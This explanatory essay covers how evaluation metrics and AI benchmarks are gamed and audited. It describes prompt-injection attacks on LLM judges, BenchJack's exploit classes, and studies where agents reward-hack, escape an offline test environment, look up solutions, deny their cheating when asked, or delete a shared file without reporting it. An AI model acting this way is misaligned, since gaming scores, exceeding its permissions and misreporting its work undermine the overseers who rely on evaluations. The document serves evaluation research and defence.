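Suppose an AI project uses five metrics. It trains a model on a reward and uses a second score to pick the best of 41 checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. It enters the best of 27 variants on a leaderboard. Before release, the model may take a safety test up to three times, and only the best result counts. The fifth metric is displayed on a dashboard, but nobody acts on it.

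The table's pressure values for repeated attempts come from the best-of-n formula. The 10 nats for training and all the fragility values are invented for illustration, and a real project would have to measure them. The last column is pressure multiplied by fragility.

| Metric | Pressure (nats) | Fragility (points per nat) | Discrepancy from pressure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
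| Checkpoint score | 2.74 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Leaderboard score | 2.33 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Release test | 0.43 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Dashboard figure | 0 | 20 | 0 |

If we rank the metrics by optimisation pressure alone, the training reward is the most suspect and the release test is fourth. If we also include fragility, the release test moves to first and the checkpoint score drops from second to fourth. The dashboard figure is the most fragile metric, but it stays last as long as nobody acts on it.

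Lyu's measurements include a reversal of this kind, in which the metric under about a sixth of the pressure was the less trustworthy one. That metric, affiliation-F1, gives credit for detections that are merely near the right time. The best of three random attempts (0.4 nats) scored within 10 per cent of the best real detector on about a quarter of 250 test series. Under a stricter metric, VUS-PR, the best of 41 random attempts (2.7 nats) came that close on only 8 per cent of the series. The size of the difference varies between data collections. On one called NAB, random attempts came that close under VUS-PR on 25 per cent of the series, also with 41 attempts.

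The ranking is most useful for deciding what to measure next. In the example, the release test is a bigger worry than the training reward only if its fragility is above about 11.6 points per nat. If the team can't tell whether that fragility is 5 or 15, it should investigate the release test before measuring the training KL divergence more precisely. Multiplying fragility by pressure is only a rough method, because fragility changes with pressure, as it did in the normal selection model and the drawer example.

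Nats also don't measure how much a mistake matters. Suppose the release test is pass or fail, and an unsafe model passes by luck 5 per cent of the time. With three independent tries, its chance of passing at least once is 14 per cent. That change amounts to only 0.06 nats, although the chance of releasing an unsafe model has almost tripled. The figure is lower than the 0.43 in the table because the best-of-n formula assumes that scores don't tie. A team should therefore list separately how much harm a wrong decision would do.

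Recording zero optimisation pressure for the dashboard metric can also make it look more independent than it is. Nobody selects on it directly, but it may share errors with the training reward, as COMET and BLEURT did in translation. A dashboard metric of the same type as the reward would therefore be under some indirect pressure.

### Pressure that goes unrecorded

Outsiders often can't see how much selection has taken place, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena. The number of attempts is likely to rise over time. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* models this number as growing with competition, and notes that AI makes each attempt easier.

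Optimisation pressure is easy to underestimate when selection happens at several levels. Suppose four teams each submit the best of four models, and their company publishes the best of the four submissions. The published model is the best of 16, which is 1.8 nats. Adding the two steps, at 0.64 nats each, gives only 1.3 because the second round selects from candidates that the first has already pushed towards high scores. The company needs a count of all the attempts, including those the teams discarded.

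Pressure also builds up over generations of a product. If a developer starts each training run from its previous release and measures KL divergence from there, the measurement resets to zero each time, but the behaviour that earlier rewards encouraged remains. Measuring from the first model would avoid this, but new models often have a different design or training data, and the comparison is then of little use for judging the metric.

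Optimisation pressure is even harder to measure when everyone adapts to the same metric. *CHASE* (2026) studies a population of documents that repeatedly changes to suit one fixed ranking system. Each document competes against others that have also adapted, so each round of optimisation changes the conditions for the next. The KL divergence between one author's current and earlier styles would miss most of this. For example, a website owner who changes nothing can lose places because everyone else has learned what ranks well.

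The pressure that incentives put on people has no unit. A bonus worth 10 per cent of salary is easy to record, but its effect depends on how much people need the money and how easily they can raise the score without doing better work. In principle, researchers could compare behaviour before and after a bonus, as they do with a model's outputs, but they rarely have a complete record of what people would otherwise have done. A team can only rank metrics tied to these incentives roughly, by the money or status at stake, how often people see their scores, and whether they control any part of the measurement. Such control can matter a great deal, as it did when European carmakers paid the laboratories that tested their cars.

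## Testing a metric with worthless outputs

A team can often count the attempts made on a metric, but it is harder to find out how easily the metric can be gamed. The simplest test is to score outputs that certainly lack the quality the metric is meant to measure. If they score well, a system could score well without having that quality.

The simplest version of the test uses an agent that does nothing. τ-bench tests AI agents on customer requests for an airline and a shop. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that stops immediately passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks. In some tasks the agent should refuse the request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. An agent that does nothing can pass these tasks because the scorer mainly checks the final state of the database, which a correct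 refusal leaves unchanged.

A good agent that reads the booking and then refuses deserves this credit, but it scores the same on such a task as an agent that crashed. Benchmark designers can at least publish the score of an agent that does nothing. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks that people might delegate to an agent, reports that a do-nothing agent passes none of its 397 validation tasks.

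*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on machine-learning competitions on a scale where 0 is the score of a do-nothing submission and 100 is the threshold for a gold medal. On a similar scale for τ-bench's airline tasks, with 0 for the do-nothing agent and 100 for a perfect one, an agent that passed half the tasks would score 19.

### The procedure

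A single worthless output is a weak test, because people and programs that optimise for a metric make many attempts and keep the best. The full procedure copies this:

1. Choose the no-skill generators. Include empty outputs, constant ones, random noise and something with the surface features of good work. If a generator uses part of the right answer, report it separately.
2. Fix the number of attempts in advance. Allow at least as many as real developers make, including those they discard.
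3. Define the pass line before seeing any results. It should say how close to a good system a worthless output may come, and in what share of cases.
4. Plot the share of cases in which the best worthless output comes that close, from one attempt up to the maximum.
5. Report the whole curve, the number of attempts, the results for each generator and the scores of the good systems.

### An audit of anomaly metrics

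In July 2026, Lyu applied this procedure to metrics for anomaly detectors, which score each moment in a series of readings by how unusual it looks. Researchers used to grade detectors by point adjustment, a rule that gave a detector credit for a whole anomaly if it flagged any moment of it. In 2022, other researchers showed that random scores did as well as the best detectors under this rule, and the field adopted new metrics. Lyu tested 11 replacement metrics and included the old one as a control.

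The main data were 250 series with one anomaly each. For every series, Lyu generated 41 attempts: ten each of random noise, a random walk (where each value is the previous one plus a random step), a single spike in a random place and a regular pattern of spikes, plus one constant score. Lyu compared these with the best of six real detectors on the same series. A metric counted as inflated on a series if the best random attempt reached at least 90 per cent of that detector's score, and as gameable if this happened on at least 25 per cent of the series.

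| Metric | Series inflated, 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 41 attempts | Attempts to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 3 |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 11 |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | Not reached |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% | Not reached |

With one attempt, none of the replacement metrics could be gamed, either on this collection of data or on five others. With 41 attempts, affiliation-F1 did worse than the discredited metric it was meant to improve on, which was inflated on about 76 per cent of the series. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR come from the same software package, and researchers report them interchangeably, but with 41 attempts VUS-ROC was inflated on 131 series where VUS-PR was not, and the reverse never happened.

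Moving the 90 per cent line to 85 or 95, or the 25 per cent line to 20 or 30, did not change any metric's class at 41 attempts. It matters more that Lyu picked the best attempt separately for each series. A benchmark result normally averages over many series. If a random detector's score on each series were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its average over 250 series would have a standard deviation of only 0.018. The best of 41 such averages would be about 0.54, far below a good detector's. The high percentages are therefore mainly a reason to distrust results on one or a few series, or results from developers who choose a different run for each series.

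A comparison with real detectors also needs detectors that score well. The metric range-AUC-PR was inflated on 52 per cent of the series, but the real detectors scored below 0.6 on all of them. Lyu attributes the inflation to a poor reference and not to gaming. The metric still looks unusable, because the best worthless attempt and the best real detector had the same median score, 0.51. For affiliation-F1 and the ROC metrics, the real detectors scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the inflated series, so a weak reference can't explain their inflation.

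A metric that fails the test can still be useful for comparing real detectors. The metrics mostly agreed on how to rank the six detectors, though they often disagreed about which was best.

### Why ROC scores climb and precision-recall scores do not

VUS-ROC is based on the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random anomalous moment scores higher than a random normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, but a single run can land far from that. A random walk changes slowly, so all the moments of a short anomaly get nearly the same score and land together at a random place in the ranking. About one time in ten, the anomaly scores above 90 per cent of the normal moments, which gives an area of about 0.9. The best real detectors score close to 1, so 0.9 is high enough to count as inflated.

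The chance that at least one of ten random walks does this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, close to the 60 per cent that Lyu measured. Pure noise adds almost nothing to this chance, because it scores each moment of the anomaly independently and the high and low scores average out. The result for VUS-ROC therefore seems to depend on only the ten random walks among the 41 attempts. If all 41 had been random walks, the same calculation would give 99 per cent. A tester who had used only noise might have concluded that VUS-ROC was safe.

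Precision is the share of flagged moments that are really anomalous. Suppose a series has 30,000 moments, of which 100 are anomalous, and a lucky random walk ranks the anomaly above 90 per cent of the normal moments. To catch the anomaly, it must also flag the 2,990 normal moments that rank higher, so its precision is only about 3 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent precision only if at most 100 of the 29,900 normal moments rank above the anomaly, which happens about once in 300 attempts. The best worthless attempt had a median VUS-PR score of 0.03, against 0.47 for the best real detector.

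This protection depends on anomalies being rare. If a tenth of all moments were anomalous, the same lucky walk would have a precision of 53 per cent. That probably helps explain why VUS-PR held up less well on the NAB data, where the typical share of anomalous moments is 10 per cent.

Affiliation-F1 gives credit for near misses, so a single random attempt typically scores 0.68. A worthless detector can therefore reach 0.9 with only a little luck.

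### Constant answers and language-model judges

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested judges with "null models", programs that give the same answer to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compared each answer with one from a real model. The researchers first tried fixed answers written to persuade the judge, such as a claim that the answer met every criterion. These won less than 1 per cent of the comparisons.

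The researchers then wrote a fixed response that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt. It contained an instruction to ignore the text above, followed by a fake question asking for no output and two empty answers. The judge compared these empty answers instead of the real ones, and because it tended to prefer whichever answer came first, it picked the label that belonged to the null model. This response had a win rate of 76.8 per cent, and a random search for a better opening raised it to 86.5. The best verified real model at the time had 57.5. Without the benchmark's correction for length, the first figure would have been 59.5. The researchers tuned the opening on public questions from elsewhere, so keeping the benchmark's questions secret would not have helped.

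A year later, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) found a much simpler failure by accident. They were training a model, using a language model to judge each answer against a correct one. The trained model's answers shrank to phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

Zhao and colleagues then gave ten near-empty answers, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges. On one set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66 per cent of the time on average, GPT-4o 10 per cent and Claude 4 under 1 per cent. The researchers trained new judges on 20,000 extra examples of opening sentences with no solution, all marked as wrong. The smaller new judge accepted none of the ten answers on the same questions, but the larger one still accepted a lone comma about 5 per cent of the time on another set.

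A tester can check a judge that compares two answers by giving it the same answer twice, so that any preference is an error. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, set two pass thresholds in advance. The judge had to show a preference between identical answers less than 5 per cent of the time and pick the better of two different answers at least 75 per cent of the time. The statistical bounds, not just the measured rates, had to meet these thresholds. In their main test of two judges, neither showed a preference in any of 102 identical pairs, which puts the true rate below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

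The 75 per cent threshold guards against a judge that scores perfectly on identical pairs by calling everything a tie. Under stricter instructions, the two judges found the better answer only 59 and 79 per cent of the time. The threshold applies to the lower bound of each rate, so both judges failed, the second narrowly at 74.5 per cent.

Usami and colleagues also show why testers should report each type of worthless output separately. In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B picked no winner in any of the 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but it picked one in all 80 pairs of empty or blank texts. The combined error rate of 67 per cent would have misrepresented both results. A developer who removes blank answers before judging can ignore the errors on those 80 pairs.

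### Scorers that grade the report instead of the work

Programs that check outputs by fixed rules can have the same weakness as judges. In *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined GameASG-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can build working computer games. For a game about running a fast-food business, they wrote a 219-line shell that displays ten fixed blocks and a moving bar. It has no player, food, counter or customers, but it reports to the tests that all of these exist. The shell passed all 20 checks, while a real 803-line game generated in the normal way passed 19.

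Most of the checks read the state that the game reports. The image checks require only that the screen isn't blank and that it changes over time. The specification requires the reported state to match what players see, but no check in this task verifies it. The shell's score shows that a perfect score on this task doesn't require a game. It doesn't show that agents produce such shells by themselves, because Mao and colleagues built this one using the check code, and it covers only one of the 47 tasks.

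In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) used worthless submissions to audit and repair a benchmark called ComtradeBench. An agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the resulting list. The scorer gave 0.648 out of 1 to an empty file with well-formatted supporting documents. It gave 0.987 to both a list of invented records and the correct list. The researchers then submitted the correct records with a report that contradicted them, which lowered the score by 0.398.

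A script that used no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for the two leading models. The script's output had some value, but the surrounding program did the downloading, retrying and cleaning, so the score depended very little on the model.

These were separate faults, and fixing one wasn't enough. When Zhang and colleagues compared submissions with the true records but left the work to the surrounding program, all the models still tied. When they gave the models the work and also scored the records themselves, eight models' results ranged from 0 to 0.974. A tester should therefore replace both the output and the model with something worthless, because each replacement can reveal a fault that the other misses.

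Sometimes an ordinary run provides the worthless output. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary. The benchmark's check marked the submission as invalid, but the scorer still awarded full marks.

### Letting an optimiser look for blind spots

All these tests require someone to think of the worthless output. An optimiser can instead search for outputs that score too well, and people can then inspect them.

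Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) tested COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They had a translation model produce 100 candidates for each sentence, then let COMET and a simpler metric each choose one. When they compared the choices side by side, they noticed that COMET often chose translations with the wrong numbers or names. One gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band.

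They then found that 4.4 per cent of all numbers were wrong when BLEU was used to choose translations. With COMET, the figure was 7.2 per cent for the 2020 version and 16.6 per cent for the 2021 version. To confirm the cause, they changed single words and numbers in good translations. Changing a number lowered the 2020 version's score by 0.04 on average, while changing an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.23.

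An earlier test, which compared correct translations with copies that had the wrong numbers, missed this weakness because COMET mostly preferred the correct ones. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so slightly better wording elsewhere can easily outweigh the small penalty for a wrong number. Amrhein and Sennrich tried to remove the weakness by retraining COMET with about 61,000 extra examples that included wrong numbers and names. The retrained metric chose fewer translations with such errors, but still more than the simpler metrics did.

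Training a model against a metric tests the metric harder than choosing among candidate outputs does. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models with each of six metrics as the reward. With BLEURT, the English-to-German model learned to translate unrelated sentences into the same few lines of German praising a hotel's location and staff. It gave one version of this text for 689 of about 3,000 test sentences. The model's BLEURT score rose by 15 per cent, while its BLEU score fell to zero. BLEURT gave the hotel text 0.83 even when the correct translation was "May the sunshine always be with you".

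The collapse did not happen when Yan and colleagues used BLEURT to train models that translated into English, so a metric can pass this test in one language and fail it in another. Once someone has found a worthless text that scores well, testers can add it to their no-skill outputs and try it on later versions of the metric without training a model.

If the metric is a neural network that testers can run themselves, they can calculate which small changes would raise an output's score fastest. In *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission*, Klement, Masuyama and colleagues (2026) tried this on DNSMOS, which estimates how good recorded speech sounds. After 200 small steps, the average score had risen from 2.83 to 4.18, compared with only about 3.2 for clean studio-quality speech, although listeners could barely perceive the change. The transcription error rate stayed at 0.37,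 and a measure of whether the system detected speech at the right times did not change either.

This is an upper limit on what training might do, and mild optimisation can fall far short of it. When Klement and colleagues included DNSMOS as a small part of their training reward, their system scored 2.84, slightly below the 2.89 of a version trained without it. But several competitors scored above 3.5, higher than clean speech. The researchers suspected that some teams had exploited the metric unintentionally.

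### What passing does not show

Passing the test shows only that a metric withstood the outputs and searches the tester tried. If Zheng and colleagues had stopped after trying constant responses written to persuade the judge, AlpacaEval would have looked almost immune. Optimising a meaningless string without the fake contest was ineffective, so computing power alone didn't find the weakness. The attack worked because the researchers understood how the judge's prompt was built.

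A search can also find worthless outputs that fool a judge more often than those on a fixed list. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) looked for new phrases among the words to which each judge assigned a high probability of coming next. These phrases produced false-positive rates above 90 per cent in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The ten near-empty answers from the earlier study had rates of only 54 to 72 per cent. A judge trained to reject the outputs on a published list could pass a test based on that list and still accept other phrases.

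An overall score can pass this kind of test while one of its components fails. *Matter to Mechanism* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants in materials science, tested its scoring with jargon, copied problem terms and long fake reasoning. All three lowered the overall score by 0.03 to 0.05 but raised the component that measures how well an answer fits the problem. Copying the problem's terms raised that component by 0.13. A developer who used that component alone as a reward could not rely on the test of the overall score.

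The number of random attempts is therefore a poor guide to safety when the optimiser can read the scorer's code or learn from its feedback. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), three leading language models tried to make programs for graphics chips run faster, with detailed feedback after each attempt. Although nobody asked them to exploit the benchmark, 16 of the 53 improvements failed on settings it had not measured, some because the code detected the measured settings and was fast only there. Random code would almost never contain such a shortcut, so a test with worthless programs would not have predicted it.

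## Auditing the scoring procedure for exploits

Testing a scorer with worthless outputs shows how it grades submitted work. But an AI agent can usually also read and write files and run commands, and can sometimes search the internet, so it may be able to find the answers or change the program that grades it.

In the selection models, a candidate needed luck to get a large error, and larger errors took more attempts. An agent that can overwrite its own result can produce an error as large as the whole scale in one attempt. Training can then make this routine. If a model takes a shortcut in one run out of 1,000, about 6.9 nats of optimisation (the natural logarithm of 1,000) are enough to make it take the shortcut every time. OpenAI's summarisation models were typically still improving at that level of optimisation.

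In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported that models from different developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting the set-up of a task. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that evaluators increasingly need to think about loopholes because models may have learned during training to exploit them.

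The most serious case so far came in July 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to trick the benchmark's automatic scorer.

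### Attacking a benchmark before release

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for such weaknesses before anyone relies on the scores. They sorted the causes of reported cases of cheating into eight classes of flaw, then audited ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. The last column below gives the number of benchmarks on which each class was a main route to a high score, and some benchmarks had two main routes.

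| Flaw class | What is wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can change things the scorer depends on | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution, on the machine or online | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The scorer runs or interprets material that the agent wrote | 2 |
| Prompt injection | Text in the output can sway the language model that grades it | 0 |
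| Weak string matching | The right keywords earn credit without the right work | 1 |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer accepts results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need, such as full control of the machine | 0 |

An audit has three stages:

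1. Mapping. BenchJack installs the benchmark and finds its scoring functions, its task files and the environment where the agent works. It marks every point at which the scorer handles something the agent controls.
2. Scanning. It checks those points against the eight classes, with help from standard tools that search code for risky patterns. It records the location and severity of each flaw in a list.
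3. Building an exploit. It writes a run that gets the highest score it can without solving any task, then tests and improves it.

The third stage exists because a score is easier to check than a claim that code is unsafe. BenchJack must start the benchmark the official way, with a default or minimal agent. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. The resulting score is a no-skill baseline, like that of a do-nothing agent, except that it comes from an opponent that has read the scoring code.

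BenchJack's exploits worked on all ten benchmarks. They achieved near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, which combines very different kinds of task, the exploit worked on every task in one part of the benchmark but on fewer than 90 per cent of tasks overall.

BenchJack also listed 219 separate flaws, but the number of flaws is a poor guide to how bad a benchmark is. Most flaws affected either one task or every task, and a single flaw that affects every task is enough to make the whole score meaningless. Some flaws can't be exploited alone. Internet access, for example, does no harm if nothing useful is online.

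The near-perfect scores are an upper limit on what a model might score by exploiting the benchmarks. BenchJack read each benchmark's code to plan its attack, whereas a model under evaluation often has to discover the weakness during the run. This difference matters less for popular benchmarks, because their code is public and developers train models on public code.

Wang and colleagues also turned the flaw classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. The questions fall into seven groups. Six cover isolation, the handling of inputs, language-model judges, scoring, evaluation logic and permissions, and the seventh covers trial attacks before release. A person has to work through the list again for every new version of a benchmark, so Wang and colleagues automated the process.

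### Patching and attacking again

BenchJack can also help repair a benchmark. A second coding agent, the defender, reads the exploit and the list of flaws, then changes the benchmark's code. BenchJack audits the new version from the beginning. The loop stops when BenchJack can't build another exploit or when the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

After one round of patching, the original exploits had almost stopped working on nearly all the benchmarks. When BenchJack attacked again, however, the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. A team that tested its repairs only by rerunning the old exploits would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

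Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original designs. The four benchmarks that held up had better isolation, fixed scoring rules and a strict format for results. If the agent and the scorer run in the same process, a patch can block one route between them but leaves others open, so the designer has to separate the two.

Wang and colleagues ran two more rounds on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, which they had picked because the first patch worked on them. The share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100 per cent to under 10 per cent on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. This is encouraging, but benchmarks that weren't selected this way would probably do worse.

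A result of zero also means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. The attacker and defender both used Claude Code, so a weakness that this coding agent tends to overlook could survive every round. A stricter scorer may also start to reject honest work. After each patch, a team should therefore rerun some known good solutions as well as attack the scorer again.

A benchmark can avoid much of this if its designers separate the agent from the scorer at the start. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) did so for 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. When the agent finishes, the benchmark freezes only the files the agent was asked to produce, and a separate offline program grades them with its own clean copy of the checking code. Before release, the designers told agents to maximise their scores without doing the work, and in some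 trials the agents had the grader's source code.

### Reading the record of each run

A reviewer can also do an audit after a run, by reading the record of the agents' commands and results to see how they earned their scores.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden string, the flag, by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system or decoding something. The agents could search the web and look up general techniques. Kouremetis counted it as cheating if an agent looked for a published solution to the task or searched the test infrastructure for the flag.

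In the baseline condition, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. So 37.1 per cent of all passes involved cheating. All but one of the models cheated at least once, and counting the passes that involved cheating made one model's score about five times as high.

The models' true ability lies between the two figures. A model that looked up a solution might have solved the task without it, so 26.1 per cent is a lower limit. The models cheated in 33.0 per cent of all runs, made up of 15.4 per cent that passed and 17.6 per cent that failed. An audit of only the passing runs would therefore have missed more than half of the cheating.

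Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites a NIST audit that found it in 0.3 per cent of logs and another study that found it in 3.4 per cent of successful runs. Differences in the models, their tools and the definition of cheating could all have contributed to the gap, so it doesn't show that the earlier reviewers missed cases.

The baseline instructions did not forbid anything, so an agent that searched the web for a solution was using a tool it had been given without breaking a rule. The resulting pass is still useless as a measure of hacking skill, but it is only weak evidence that the model would disobey a rule. Two further conditions tested whether models would disobey explicit rules. One told them to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the solution. The other listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

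Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent of runs under the strictest instructions. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards the test infrastructure. Instructions seemed to increase cheating in four models. But each model had only 23 runs per condition, so one extra case adds more than 4 percentage points, and some of these increases may be due to chance.

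A table in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives another example of an instruction that didn't help. The rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent with the original prompt and 95 per cent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. An instruction takes little effort to add and often reduces cheating greatly, but a team can't assume it worked without checking the records again.

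### Asking the model

Asking models whether they had cheated would be much easier than auditing the scoring procedure. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tested this approach on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal by an unintended shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. It does not treat cheating as proof that a model intended to deceive.

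All five models tried to cheat on AISI's hacking tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the rates as 14.1 per cent of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. With about 475 runs per OpenAI model, the differences among those three could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of training matter more.

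A reviewer has to look at the models' actions, because the models did not reliably admit what they had done when asked afterwards, and they often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. When asked, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

### Automated reviewers and human rulings

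People can't read all these records. Kouremetis's 1,518 runs, for example, contained about 168,000 messages. A language model therefore usually does the first reading, and the reported rate depends on how well the model does this.

Language models are good at detecting cheating when the evidence is obvious. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for example by editing the test files. When checked against human review, a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests improved detection very little.

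Judges are much worse at detecting cheating when it lies in the method used to reach an answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for science and mathematics solutions that reach the correct answer by guessing, searching or fitting a remembered formula instead of deriving it. They estimate that such shortcuts produced 8.2 to 44.1 per cent of correct answers, depending on the model. The rate rose with difficulty, from 2.2 per cent on common problems to 28.3 per cent on olympiad problems and 37.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

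Ren and colleagues checked their automated judge by having experts with doctorates label 300 solutions. The judge agreed with the experts about 75 per cent of the time and found 61 per cent of the shortcuts that the experts had found. Ren and colleagues therefore call their shortcut rates lower bounds.

This doesn't follow, because the judge also flagged legitimate solutions. The published rates imply that experts had cleared about a third of the solutions it flagged, and that it flagged about 17 per cent of all the solutions they cleared. If its error rates were the same elsewhere, it would flag about 19 per cent of a set of answers in which only 5 per cent were shortcuts. For one model, Kimi K3, it flagged only 12.3 per cent of answers, so its false-positive rate must have been lower there. The error rates evidently vary between models or tasks, so nobody can correct the flagging rates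 with a single factor.

The human rulings are also uncertain, because only one expert labelled each solution and the definition is open to interpretation. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimated their size from the sixth root of the product, then tested nearby numbers until it found the right six. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the model's check proves the answer. Whether the model cheated depends on whether the goal is to find the primes or to show a particular skill.

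Instructing models not to take shortcuts on a set of hard mathematics problems reduced their reported accuracy from 50.6 to 37.3 per cent, and the models declined to answer 27.3 per cent of the questions. The share of answers that the judge rated both correct and properly derived fell from 41.2 to 35.2 per cent. Of the 13.3 points lost, 7.3 were shortcuts and 6.0 were answers the judge would have accepted. The instruction made reported accuracy a better measure of properly derived answers, but it also discouraged a good deal of valid work.

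Evaluators can reduce a judge's errors by giving it less to decide. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) audited 119 records of AI agents doing research tasks, without looking at the final scores. The judge has to quote the record for each act it describes, and a program discards any quote that doesn't appear there word for word. The judge then answers a narrow question three times, such as whether the act breaks a particular rule, and the majority answer is used. A run with *k* violations scores 1/(1 + *k*), so one violation halves the score regardless of the run's length.

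When the same judge repeated the whole audit, which also covers how agents handle evidence, scores changed by a median of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a different judge, the median change was 0.08. The method is therefore fairly consistent, but two judges can agree and both be wrong. The audit also compared the agents' claims with the logged results and found that only 16 to 29 per cent of the improvements they claimed were real.

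Human checks are still necessary for close cases. Kouremetis had a language model read every record and a program search for patterns the model might have missed. The model then rechecked any disagreements, and a person settled those that remained. AISI reviews records by hand for all its published capability results, which slows evaluations down. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

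### Have the newest models stopped cheating?

In December 2026, several news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

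The reward hacking test in Faisal's report has 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent each. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 per cent, and four models with downloadable weights ranged from 16.6 to 44.1 per cent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

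The best evidence that cheating has fallen is a comparison of two Anthropic models on this test. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 per cent. The error range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

It is harder to compare these rates with those from other studies, because each one counted something different:

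| Source | What counted as cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kouremetis | Looking for the solution online or the flag in the test infrastructure | 33.0% of runs with no rule against it, 8.5% with the strictest |
| AISI | Taking a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs |
| Ren and colleagues | Reaching a correct answer without a valid derivation | 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers |
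| Cole and colleagues | Pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering | 1.3% of runs |
| Gray Swan | Fooling the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs |

Gray Swan's definition is the broadest. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. This is harmful but has little in common with looking up a flag.

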